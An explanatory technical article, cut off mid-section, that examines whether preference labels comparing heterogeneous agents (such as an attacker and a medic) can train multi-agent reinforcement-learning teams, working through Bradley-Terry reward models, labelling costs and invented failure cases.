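# The homogeneity assumption in comparing policies across agents with different roles

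## Teams, roles and three ways to compare behaviour

Some methods for training teams of artificial agents rely on the homogeneity assumption, which holds that one scale of merit applies to all the agents being compared, so that swapping two of them would change nothing that matters. The methods rely on it when a person or a program judges which of two teammates contributed more and that judgement is used to decide which behaviour to reinforce. The assumption may be harmless for a squad of identical drones, but this is much less obvious for an attacker and a medic, since they do different jobs and good work by one looks nothing like good work by the other.

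### The cooperative setting

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment. In cooperative settings, they all receive the same reward.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, a paper on training such teams from recorded data, give the usual formal model. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives only a partial view of it, the observation $o_i$, and picks an action $a_i$. The actions of all $n$ agents form a joint action $A = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which moves the environment to a new state and produces a single number, the shared reward $r(s, A)$. The agents' common aim is to maximise the expected value of

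$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, A_t),$$

the team return, in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An invented team in a simulated skirmish has two agents, an attacker and a medic. The attacker can move and shoot, and it observes enemies within range. The medic can move and heal, and it observes the health of a nearby teammate. Each has a role, which is a job determined by its abilities, information or assignment. The two are heterogeneous agents because they differ in what they observe, what they can do and how their actions affect the world. Heterogeneous agents may also differ in their objectives, but here both receive the same reward, 1 if the team wins the skirmish and 0 if it loses.

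Most methods train the agents centrally and run them separately. During training, the learning program has access to the full state and every agent's actions. After training, each agent, such as the medic, acts only on its own observations. A score used only in training can therefore include information that no single agent has, and an evaluation of the team's behaviour can use information from the whole battlefield.

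### Preference labels in place of a hand-written reward

It is hard to write a good reward for a team. Rewarding only victory is simple, but the attacker and the medic may play thousands of skirmishes before they win one, and until then every run earns zero. Rewards for intermediate steps give more guidance but require more judgement, such as deciding how many points to give for a kill and how many for a healed wound. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give the example of mobile robots that explore terrain while stationary robots guard key locations, and warn that a hand-made balance of rewards between the two can be fragile. Some desirable behaviour, such as "fluid teamwork", is difficult to define mathematically. A reward that seems right may also have a loophole, and Bui and colleagues note that learning algorithms can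 reach high returns through behaviour that nobody wanted. Rewards are also hard to design for teams of language models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, observe that complete and accurate metrics for the models' joint work are often unavailable and hard to combine.

Preference labels do not use the points. A labeller, which may be a person, a language model or a script, compares two pieces of behaviour and records only which is better. The pieces are usually segments, which are short, fixed-length stretches of recorded behaviour. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "preference" differently, to mean the trade-off that a team should strike among several objectives.

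To train agents from such labels, most methods first fit a reward model, a function that gives behaviour a numerical score, so that its scores agree with the labels as well as possible. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If A has the score $s_A$ and B has the score $s_B$, the chance that the labeller prefers A is

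$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the labeller chooses A. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the labeller should choose A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

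A segment's score is typically the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to its steps. Fitting the model means adjusting it to reduce a penalty, $-\log P$, on the labeller's actual choice. At a score difference of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so labels that were less probable under the model change it more. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agents on the fitted scores. Some methods, including O-MAPL, skip the separate reward model and fit the agents' estimates of future reward directly to the labels, but keep the same formula.

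In much of this research, no person makes the labels. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains them by comparing the total rewards of two episodes (complete runs of the task) or by using a language model. Mu and colleagues use hand-made rules for each role. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, a study of unmanned boats, use a script that ChatGPT wrote. Experiments like these can show that a method learns from consistent labels, but not that a person could supply them. This matters because the homogeneity assumption is partly about which questions a labeller can sensibly answer.

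### Three questions about an attacker and a medic

Suppose the labeller has two ten-second recordings of the team. In recording X, the attacker kills two enemies, while the medic wanders out of reach and heals nobody. In recording Y, the attacker misses nearly every shot, and the medic keeps the attacker alive under heavy fire. The labeller can turn these recordings into labels in three ways.

| Comparison | What the labeller compares | The question |
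|---|---|---|
| Team-level | The whole team in X with the whole team in Y | In which recording did the team do better? |
| Cross-agent | The attacker with the medic, within one recording | In this recording, who contributed more, the attacker or the medic? |
| Same-agent | The medic in X with the medic in Y, and separately the attacker in X with the attacker in Y | In which recording did this agent do its own job better? |

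A labeller would probably pick X for the team and for the attacker, and Y for the medic. The cross-agent question is easy for recording X, where the medic did nothing useful. It is harder for recording Y, where the medic did its job well but killed nobody, while the attacker did its job badly but still inflicted whatever damage the team did. To answer it, the labeller needs a way to weigh healing against shooting, which the recording doesn't provide.

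All three comparisons are in use. O-MAPL, the language-model teams of Liu and colleagues, and an earlier method from *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024) use team-level labels. Kim and colleagues use cross-agent labels in their work on boats. So does *DPM*, a 2024 workshop paper by Kang, Lee and Yun in which language models judge individual agents' contributions as well as whole recordings. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds same-agent labels to team-level ones, and MAGPIE, a method by Mu and colleagues, uses only same-agent labels.

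### Why researchers began to compare teammates

Team-level labels are weak at credit assignment, though they seem the natural choice for a team with one shared reward. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines credit assignment as attributing credit or blame to individual agents for the team's success or failure.

Suppose the reward model scores each agent separately and adds up the scores. The label "X is better than Y" then gives information only about the two totals. If X's total is higher by 1, the attacker may have been better by 3 in recording X and the medic worse by 2, which is roughly what happened. But the attacker could also have been *worse* by 1 and the medic *better* by 2. Both versions predict the label with a probability of 73%, so the label gives no reason to choose between them. A reward model that learns the wrong version will train the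 medic to wander off.

More labels help, provided that the recordings combine good and bad attackers with good and bad medics in enough different ways. This may be feasible with two agents, but the number of combinations multiplies with each further agent. Liu and colleagues name sparse coverage of these combinations as one of the main obstacles to learning from team-level labels. Kou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a team of three, where the labeller prefers one segment to another although the third agent performed better in the rejected one. Training on the team-level label alone then makes no use of what that agent did well. They expect such mixtures wherever, for example, human operators of unequal skill controlled the robots that produced the data.

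One response is to keep the team-level labels and have the software infer each agent's share. *Decoding Global Preferences* uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to capture how the agents depend on one another and how events unfold over time. O-MAPL learns a separate value estimate for each agent and a weighted combination of them. Such a split is hard to verify from outside. Kou and colleagues plotted the *Decoding Global Preferences* model's predicted rewards against the true ones in a simulated StarCraft battle, and found that the model failed to reconstruct the true rewards. This result comes from a single task, and Kou and colleagues were presenting a competing method.

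The other response is to ask the labeller who deserves the credit when the team's result doesn't show it. Kim and colleagues argue that team-level feedback is too coarse to guide particular agents. They tested an alternative on a team of five boats defending an island. The labeller marks each boat in an episode as good or poor, and the reward model learns to score every good boat above every poor one. For a rule against boats crossing each other's paths, the reward model predicted the labels with 99.3% accuracy, against 80.6% with team-level labels. For a rule that each defender should take on one intruder, the figures were 94.7% and 84.0%. For a rule that boats should stay inside a circle, both kinds of label gave 99.9%. The finer labels therefore helped with the two rules about how the boats behaved towards one another.

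These differences are large, but the five defenders all had the same speed and the same three steering commands, and a script assigned the labels using fixed criteria. The result is decent evidence for finer labels in a uniform team, but we can't infer much from it about an attacker and a medic.

### The assumption, and the objection to it

With cross-agent labels, the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula belong to two agents instead of two recordings. The formula subtracts the medic's score from the attacker's, which makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing in the same unit. This is the homogeneity assumption. Comparing the medic with itself, or the team with itself, does not require it.

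In August 2026 Mu and colleagues named this assumption as one of three limitations of earlier work on learning from preferences in teams. Three of the four researchers had presented an earlier version of their method at a conference in 2025, so the objection may be older. They write that judging agent *i* to have contributed more than agent *j* implicitly assumes that the agents have similar roles and behaviours. Where agents differ in observations, actions and objectives, they call direct comparisons "either meaningless or misleading". These are separate objections. If a comparison is meaningless, it has no right answer and the labels are noise. A misleading comparison may have an answer, even one that every labeller would give, but training on it still pushes an agent towards the wrong behaviour.

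The paper makes the objection in a few sentences and does not test it. The two rival preference-based methods in its experiments both use team-level labels, and neither is a cross-agent method. The paper is also inconsistent about who makes the assumption. Its review of earlier work names DPM and Kim and colleagues, which fits what those papers do. Its introduction names DPM and *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the stated task of the latter is to find a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own) from preference data, and Kim and colleagues cite it as an example of team-level feedback. The objection may well be right, but so far it rests only on an argument.

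*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also discusses a "homogeneity assumption", but uses the phrase to mean that all the people who supply labels want the same thing. When they don't, the standard ways of training language models on preferences cannot find the policy that would be best for users on average. This problem concerns the people judging, whereas comparing an attacker with a medic raises a problem with the behaviour being judged. Either can occur without the other, since a single consistent labeller may still have to decide whether the attacker outdid the medic, and labellers may disagree about two recordings even when all the agents in them are identical.

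## How agents are ranked against each other

Kang and colleagues designed DPM for tasks where the team earns rewards too rarely for the agents to learn much from them. DPM stands for Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and "dual" refers to its use of both team-level and cross-agent labels. Mu and colleagues cite a longer version of the paper from 2025 with three more authors.

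### What the labeller judges

In the cross-agent part of the procedure that Kou and colleagues describe, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every time step in a segment of the whole team's behaviour. A 50-step segment therefore yields 50 rankings. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so the order "first medic, attacker, second medic" gives three cross-agent labels: the first medic above the attacker, the first medic above the second, and the attacker above the second medic.

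Kou and colleagues point out that DPM needs a detailed text description of every environment. *MisoDICE* (2025), a method for learning from recordings of mixed quality, shows what such a description might include for a StarCraft battle. Its prompts to GPT-4o list the remaining health and shields of both sides, the number of deaths, the units' types and relative positions, the time until each weapon can fire again, and the meaning of each action. GPT-4o uses this information to choose between two recordings of a whole team, so DPM's prompts may differ, but ranking individual agents would require much the same information.

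The labeller can also work from images. In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train teams of two to four simulated robots on tasks such as herding sheep. At each time step, a model that handles both images and text receives two robots' camera views. Wang and colleagues prompt it to act as a referee and judge which robot contributed more to the team's success, with ties allowed. The prompt also explains the task, matches each image to a robot and specifies the answer format. The researchers ask about each pair twice, in both orders, because such models can favour an option based on its position alone. A team of four has six pairs, so it requires 12 answers per time step.

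Judging agents at single time steps can undervalue actions that only help later, even when all the agents are alike. A medic walking towards a wounded teammate contributes nothing at that moment, so a labeller may well rank it below a medic that is already healing, even though walking was the right thing to do. Kim and colleagues avoid this in their work on boats by having the labeller mark each boat once for the whole episode, but the mark can't then be traced to particular actions.

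### From rankings to rewards

The labels now have to become a reward. Let $r(o, a)$ be the reward model's score for taking action $a$ after observing $o$. For a cross-agent label at time step $t$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(r(o_t^i, a_t^i) - r(o_t^j, a_t^j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The simplest way to learn from both kinds of label is to add their penalties,

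$$L = L_{\text{team}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{rank}},$$

where $L_{\text{team}}$ adds up $-\log P$ over the team-level labels, $L_{\text{rank}}$ does the same for the cross-agent labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rankings. Kang and colleagues give no formula in their abstract, so DPM's own loss may differ in detail. Kou and colleagues use a sum of this form, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, to combine team-level labels with same-agent ones. The weight matters a good deal for rankings. When all scores are equal, every label incurs a penalty of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, so a few thousand cross-agent labels would drown out a single team-level label unless $\lambda$ is tiny or the penalties are averages.

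It helps to have both team-level labels and rankings because they give information about different score differences. Two agents in recordings X and Y have four scores in total, but only differences between scores affect the labels, which leaves three numbers to find. Team-level labels give information about one, the difference between the two recordings' total scores. Rankings give information about the other two, the gap between the agents in X and the gap between them in Y. For $n$ agents, there are $2n - 1$ differences to find, of which team-level labels cover one and rankings cover $2(n - 1)$. Rankings alone would not be enough, since some agent ranks first even in a recording where all of them play badly.

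In the earlier example, team-level labels could not distinguish the correct reward model from a wrong one. The correct model scores the attacker 3 points higher in recording X than in Y and the medic 2 points lower, while the wrong model scores the attacker 1 point lower and the medic 2 points higher. The attacker's lead over the medic is therefore 5 points larger in X than in Y under the correct model, but 3 points smaller under the wrong one. Enough rankings of the attacker against the medic would expose the wrong model, provided that the labeller can judge both roles on the same scale as the team's result.

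According to Bui and colleagues, DPM and similar methods typically fit the reward model first and then train the policies on it. The agents then receive a score at every step, whereas the environment gave them almost no feedback. Any mistake in the reward model carries over into the policies, which is one of Kou and colleagues' criticisms of the approach.

Kim and colleagues keep the original reward and add the learned score to it, with a weight they choose by search. They start with boats that can already intercept intruders and train them for another 10 million steps, a tenth as many as in the original training. Mu and colleagues object that this brings back the hand-written reward that preference labels were supposed to replace. The objection is fair for teams that have no such reward, but Kim and colleagues set out to adjust a working policy.

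Wang and colleagues are more cautious about how the rankings enter training. At each time step they fit one Bradley-Terry score per robot and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Two robots whose scores differ by 1 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\psi_t$ for a robot's share at step $t$, its extra reward is proportional to

$$F_t = \gamma \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot whose share rises from 0.27 to 0.5 gains about 0.23. Over an episode of $T$ steps, however, the discounted extras cancel almost completely:

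$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \psi_T - \psi_0 = -\psi_0,$$

because Wang and colleagues set the share at the end of the episode to zero. What remains depends only on the starting position, which the robot's actions cannot change. In theory, then, bad rankings may slow learning or steer it towards a different equilibrium, but they do not alter which sets of policies are equilibria. There is no such protection when learned scores simply take the place of the reward.

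### The single scoring function

The function $r(o, a)$ has no place for the identity of the agent. Its inputs are an observation and an action, and the same inputs get the same score whichever agent supplied them. Written out in full, the homogeneity assumption is that there is one function $f$ such that, for any two agents $i$ and $j$ and any two behaviours $b$ and $b'$,

$$P(i \text{ doing } b \succ j \text{ doing } b') = \sigma\big(f(b) - f(b')\big).$$

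The agents appear only on the left side, so ranking agent $i$ above agent $j$ means the same as ranking behaviour $b$ above behaviour $b'$. This equivalence lets a training program turn a ranking of two agents into advice about what to do.

The formula makes predictions that a labeller's answers may contradict. If the two agents swap behaviours, the labeller's preference should follow the behaviour, not the agent. If they behave identically in identical circumstances, each should win half the time. Preferences should also be consistent across the team. If one behaviour beats a second 73% of the time (a score difference of 1) and the second beats a third 88% of the time (a difference of 2), the labeller should prefer the first to the third 95% of the time (a difference of 3), whichever agents are involved.

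Kim and colleagues' reward model has this form, with somewhat richer inputs. They write a boat's score as

$$\hat r^i = R(\tau^i, \tau^{-i}; \phi),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the boat's own recorded behaviour, $\tau^{-i}$ is that of the others, and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. Including the others lets the score depend on, say, whether a second boat is already chasing the same intruder. But $\phi$ carries no index $i$, so one function scores all five boats.

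Wang and colleagues do not fit a function of behaviour, since each robot gets a fresh score at each step, but they too need a common scale. They make it a premise of their mathematical analysis that the labelling model has a hidden list of numbers, one for each active robot, and that its answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with those numbers. Given this premise, they show that the error in the estimated scores is, with high probability, at most proportional to

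$$\sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{K}}$$

for $n$ robots and $K$ comparisons, so that four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The error here is the distance from the labeller's own view of who contributed what. More comparisons average out careless answers, but if the labeller consistently overrates the robot nearest the sheep, they only make the estimate of that prejudice more precise. Wang and colleagues also connect the scores to the Shapley value, which is the average difference an agent makes to the team over all the orders in which its members could join. The connection holds only if the labeller already judges by Shapley values, and they offer it as an aid to interpretation, not as something the method achieves.

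### Two identical medics

Suppose the invented team gains a second medic with the same abilities, kind of observations and job as the first. In one recording, the first medic has a badly hurt attacker in reach and heals it. The second medic faces the same situation and walks away. The labeller ranks the first above the second.

If the reward model starts with a score of 0 for everything, it gives this label a probability of 50% and a penalty of 0.69. Training adjusts the two scores to reduce the penalty. With a step size of 1, the score for healing a badly hurt teammate rises to 0.5 and the score for walking away falls to −0.5. The difference is now 1, which raises the label's probability to 73% and lowers the penalty to 0.31.

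These scores apply to both medics. When the reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the second medic, it assigns 0.5 to healing and −0.5 to walking away, although that medic healed nobody in the recording. Both medics therefore learn from the first's success and the second's mistake. Sharing the scores is sound because the second medic could have done what the first did, in the same situation and with the same effect on the team. In a larger group of identical agents, all of them learn from a good move that one discovers by chance.

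Ranking the medics against each other also avoids a problem with team-level labels. Suppose the team lost the skirmish despite the first medic's efforts. A team-level label that ranks this recording below a winning one would tend to lower the scores of everything in it, including the healing. The cross-agent label doesn't have this effect, because both medics were in the same lost battle and whatever they share cancels when the formula subtracts one score from the other.

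Separate scoring functions for the two medics would lose most of this benefit. The label would raise the first medic's score for healing and lower the second medic's score for walking away, but it would leave the second medic's score for healing at 0. The functions could even fit the label by giving the first medic the same bonus for every action. In episodes of fixed length, a constant bonus doesn't change which action is best, so neither medic would learn anything until further recordings ruled out that explanation. Kang and colleagues write of "individual reward functions", which could mean either separate functions or one function that scores each agent individually.

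Kim and colleagues' uniform team of boats is an example of this favourable case. Their loss pairs every good boat with every poor one, so a labeller who marks three boats as good and two as poor provides six comparisons with five marks. If all five boats get the same mark, there are no pairs, and the episode contributes nothing to the reward model. The boats also share one set of policy parameters, so an improvement learned from one boat's behaviour changes how all of them steer.

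Identical hardware is not quite enough to justify the inference. If a commander posts one medic to the front and keeps the other in reserve, their roles differ, and the reserve medic may be doing its job perfectly while healing nobody. An attacker and a medic differ in much more than their assignments, so teaching one to copy the other may be useless or harmful.

### The labelling cost

A pair of segments needs one team-level label. For DPM, Kou and colleagues count

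$$2T \times \binom{N}{2}$$

further labels, where $T$ is the number of time steps in a segment, $N$ is the number of agents and $\binom{N}{2} = N(N-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. The factor of 2 is there because both segments need rankings. With 50 steps and 10 agents, this comes to $2 \times 50 \times 45 = 4{,}500$ labels. With 20 agents, it is 19,000.

At five seconds per comparison, a person would need more than six hours to make the 4,500 comparisons for one pair of segments. Kou and colleagues train on 500 such pairs per dataset, which would require 2.25 million cross-agent labels. Comparing each agent only with itself takes 10 labels per pair for the same team, or 5,000 per dataset.

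The formula somewhat overstates the work if the labeller ranks all the agents at once, as Kou and colleagues describe. One ranking of 10 agents covers all 45 pairs, so GPT-4o would have to give 100 rankings per pair of segments instead of 4,500 separate answers. This is feasible for a language model, at least on a small dataset, but hardly practical for a person, who would have to put ten agents in order a hundred times to label one pair of segments. In practice, a method that ranks agents at every step depends on a machine to judge which agents contributed more.

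### The StarCraft results

Kang and colleagues tested DPM in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit. They report "significant performance improvements over baselines" when rewards are sparse. Their abstract gives no figures. It also doesn't name the maps, and neither do the accounts of DPM by Kou and colleagues and by Mu and colleagues.

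The choice of maps matters because SMAC has both uniform and mixed teams. Of the twelve maps that Kou and colleagues use for their own method, eight give the team a single type of unit, such as three or eight marines. The other four mix types, and one of them, MMM2, puts a healing unit in a team of shooters, much like the invented example of the medic and attacker. If DPM's gains came from uniform maps, they match the example of the identical medics and don't address the objection to ranking unlike agents. Gains on MMM2 would be evidence against the claim that such rankings always fail.

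Even those gains would not show that the rankings were responsible, because DPM also learns from team-level labels, and these alone might beat a method that has only a sparse reward. Running DPM with and without its rankings, on both uniform and mixed maps, would test whether the rankings help. Kou and colleagues do not test DPM on SMAC, so their paper does not provide that comparison.

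## What goes wrong when the ranked agents have different roles

Ranking unlike agents can be meaningless or misleading when their differences affect what the labels mean, but not all differences do. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts two agents as heterogeneous if they observe any situation differently, yet a labeller could probably rank two robots with slightly different cameras without doing harm.

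### A speaker and a listener

Mu and colleagues test their method on a standard task in which a speaker and a listener must cooperate. The speaker knows which landmark is the target, but its only action is to send a signal that names a landmark. The listener can move and observes the landmarks, but it needs the signal to learn which one to approach. The two agents have no observations or actions in common.

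Suppose the speaker sends the right signal on 9 steps out of 10 and the listener moves 2 metres closer to the target. If we compare 9 with 2, the speaker ranks higher, but measuring the distance in centimetres changes the 2 to 200 and puts the listener first. The ranking depends on the unit, and the recording gives no reason to prefer one.

Ranking agents by what the team would have lost without each one doesn't help much, because it shows which role is harder to do without, not how well either agent did its job. With three landmarks, a listener that receives no signal can still guess right a third of the time, but a speaker without a listener never reaches a landmark. The listener therefore ranks higher in every recording where the team succeeds.

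A labeller who has to answer anyway may guess, and random labels do some damage when they are used to train a shared scoring function. If correct and wrong signals are each preferred to the listener's movement half the time, the function fits these labels best by giving both kinds of signal the same score. The guesses then counteract any team-level labels that favour correct signals.

### The medic that learns to shoot

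A labeller may also have a definite answer because some contributions are easier to notice. Suppose the invented medic also carries a pistol, and the team earns 1 point for each enemy killed in a ten-step skirmish. If the medic heals throughout, the attacker survives and kills one enemy per step, so the team's undiscounted return is 10. If the medic fires throughout, it kills one enemy in total and the attacker dies after four steps with four kills, so the return is 5.

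The labeller notices gunfire and falling enemies but pays little attention to a recovering health bar. In 88% of comparisons, it ranks an agent that fires above one that heals, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. A shared scoring function that gives healing 0 therefore gives firing 2. Over ten steps, the medic would collect 20 points by firing and none by healing, so it learns to fire, and the team return falls from 10 to 5.

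Training both agents on the sum of their learned scores would not prevent this. The sum is 20 when the medic heals, all from the attacker, but 28 when the medic fires, because the attacker collects 8 points before it dies and the medic collects 20. Team-level labels would favour healing, since a labeller would surely prefer ten kills to five, but a large number of rankings could outweigh them.

Taking the pistol away stops the medic from copying the attacker but doesn't fix the underlying problem. If the labeller overlooks healing, it scores no higher than standing still, so the medic has no reason to heal.

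How easily visible cues mislead real labellers is less certain. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined language models that judge which step caused a failure. In one set of recordings of an agent playing a text game, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

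The off-the-shelf judges therefore did fairly well on this test, although it did not require them to choose between conspicuous and inconspicuous work. The result for the fine-tuned models is more worrying because a reward model also learns from labels, so it could learn to reward gunfire even if the labeller had better reasons for its rankings.

### Two loads out of two

In another invented case, a small robot can deliver at most 2 loads in a shift and delivers both, while a large robot can deliver 10 and delivers 6. A labeller asked which robot contributed more will correctly pick the large one, because it delivered more loads. A manager deciding which robot to buy more of might want this comparison.

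The ranking is a poor guide to improving the robots' policies. The small robot has nothing left to improve, while the large one left four loads behind. If each load is worth 1 point, the large robot's 4-point lead ranks it first 98% of the time. It would still rank first 73% of the time if it delivered only 3 loads.

The labels reflect each robot's capability rather than how well it acted, and because the robots share a scoring function, this error affects both. The large robot's behaviour scores highly even where it lost a load because of a detour. The small robot learns to attempt loads it cannot lift.

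### Work that depends on a teammate

An agent's output may also depend on what another agent passes to it. Mu and colleagues simulate a phone factory with three stages: mounting components on circuit boards, assembling the phones and testing them. One agent runs each stage and sets its speed to low, medium or high. A stage can process only the items that have reached it, and waiting items sit in a buffer of limited size. The team earns 0.5 points for each finished phone and loses 1 point for each item that overflows a buffer. There is also a small penalty for energy use.

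Suppose the mounting stage sends on 8 boards per step, while the assembly stage can handle only 3. Once the assembly buffer is full, 5 boards overflow at every step. The team loses 5 points for the overflow and earns 1.5 from three finished phones. The mounting agent is causing the loss, although it looks the most productive to an observer. The testing agent looks idle because it cannot test phones that never arrive.

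Rankings had an advantage in the example of the two identical medics because both faced the same battle, so its effects cancelled out. Here the circumstances don't cancel out, because one agent creates the conditions in which the next works. Identical agents can have the same problem if they work at different points in a chain.

Teams of language models are especially prone to this problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents reuse and transform one another's messages, so that a contribution depends on the workflow around it. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that when agents affect one another, any measure of one agent's contribution must depend on who its teammates are. A scoring function that receives only an agent's own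 behaviour therefore lacks information needed to rank contributions correctly. Kim and colleagues' reward model for their boats partly avoids this limitation, because its inputs include what the other boats did.

One can't always measure the dependence by deleting an agent and watching what happens, either. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), deleting an agent whose message others read also changes what the later agents observe, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more runs.

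### When a prejudice does no harm

Some bad rankings leave the agents' behaviour unchanged. Suppose that the labeller undervalues medics as such, and that the reward model knows which agent is the medic. The model can then fit the labels by subtracting a constant $c$ from the score of every medic action. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the medic's total becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (r_t - c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \; - \; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

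The last term doesn't depend on what the medic does, so it doesn't change the medic's best policy. The reward model doesn't need an explicit input for the role. For instance, if only medics observe a teammate's health, that observation already reveals the role.

This works only if the episode has a fixed length and each agent keeps receiving scores until the end. Suppose $c$ is 4 and acting well earns the medic 1 point per step. The medic then receives −3 at each step even when it does everything right. If its score stops when it dies, it does best to die immediately, even in a fixed-length skirmish.

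The prejudice must also be the same for everything the medic does. A labeller who undervalues medics mainly when they stand near the front line, where the attacker's work is most conspicuous, will teach them to stay away from the front. Knowing the role would not fix the earlier example of the armed medic either, because that labeller undervalued healing rather than medics, so a medic that fired would still score higher than one that healed.

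### What lopsided rankings cost

Even a harmless prejudice wastes labels. The same medic starts 4 points behind the attacker and gains 1 point by acting well. It ranks above the attacker with probability $\sigma(-3)$, or 4.7%, when it acts well, and $\sigma(-4)$, or 1.8%, when it doesn't. The labeller nearly always picks the attacker, so most of the labels only confirm that attackers outrank medics, which the reward model has already learned.

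The information one label gives about a score difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the medic ranks higher. This is the curvature of the penalty $-\log P$. The flatter the penalty is around the true difference, the more labels the training program needs to locate it.

| Comparison | Chance that the medic ranks higher, $p$ | Information per label, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Medic against an equal | 50% | 0.25 |
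| Medic acting well against the attacker | 4.7% | 0.045 |
| Medic acting badly against the attacker | 1.8% | 0.018 |

An even match gives about 5.5 times as much information as a ranking against the attacker when the medic acts well, and about 14 times as much when the medic acts badly.

The standard error of a difference estimated from $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that one side wins. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the medic acting well is worth 1 point more than the medic acting badly, with a standard error of half a point. Comparing each behaviour with the attacker takes about 315 labels for the good behaviour and another 315 for the bad. Comparing the two behaviours directly takes about 20 labels, because the good behaviour wins 73% of the time.

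A language model can supply 630 labels cheaply, so the number needn't rule out the method. Careless mistakes are harder to deal with. If the labeller picks the wrong agent by accident 5% of the time, the medic's chances become 9.3% and 6.6%. A reward model that treats these labels as correct will assign good medical work 0.37 points instead of 1, and collecting more labels won't correct this. In comparisons with an equal, the same error rate reduces the value only to 0.89. If the labeller ranks the attacker first every time, the labels give no information about the medic's behaviour.

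### Asking who did better for its role

A defender of rankings can reply that the labeller should judge which agent did better for its role, rather than which contributed more. Football supporters do something similar when they vote for a goalkeeper who has scored no goals as player of the season. By this standard, the small robot with 2 loads out of 2 outranks the large one with 6 out of 10. The medic no longer starts 4 points behind, so each label becomes more informative.

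This reply gives up the single scoring function. If $g_{\text{medic}}$ and $g_{\text{attacker}}$ are separate functions for the two roles, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{medic doing } b \succ \text{attacker doing } b') = \sigma\big(g_{\text{medic}}(b) - g_{\text{attacker}}(b')\big).$$

The labeller now needs a standard for each role and a way to convert between the standards. Writing the standards is often feasible, and Mu and colleagues do so for each agent in their experiments. They judge the speaker by whether its signal matches the target, and the listener by how precisely it reaches the landmark that the signal indicates, even if the signal is wrong. In the phone factory, their rule penalises the mounting agent for overflows at the assembly stage as well as its own, so that it cannot score well by overloading the next agent.

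The exchange rate is harder to determine. Suppose the medic healed 8 of 10 wounds and the attacker killed 6 of 10 enemies. The medic did better relative to what was possible. But if a typical medic heals 9 wounds and a typical attacker kills only 3 enemies, the attacker did better. Both standards are reasonable, but neither measures how many kills a healed wound is worth to the team. Comparing the medic with itself doesn't determine the rate either. Mu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, even unlimited labels about one agent fix its scores only up to a choice of zero point and unit.

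A labeller who can judge a medic by a medic's standard could use that standard to compare two recordings of the same medic. Ranking the medic against an attacker adds only an exchange rate between the two roles, which is the part the labeller is least equipped to judge. Asking the labeller to rank across roles therefore seems only to move the problem, unless the exchange rate comes from somewhere else.

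### How well models and people judge unlike work

Lin and colleagues come closest to testing the defence. In one of their grid worlds, one agent heals victims and another clears rubble. Two pieces of rubble always block the way to one of the victims, while a third blocks nothing, so the healer depends on which rubble the other agent clears. For one agent at a time, they prompt a language model with the agent's role and have it judge whether that agent's action improved the team's position.

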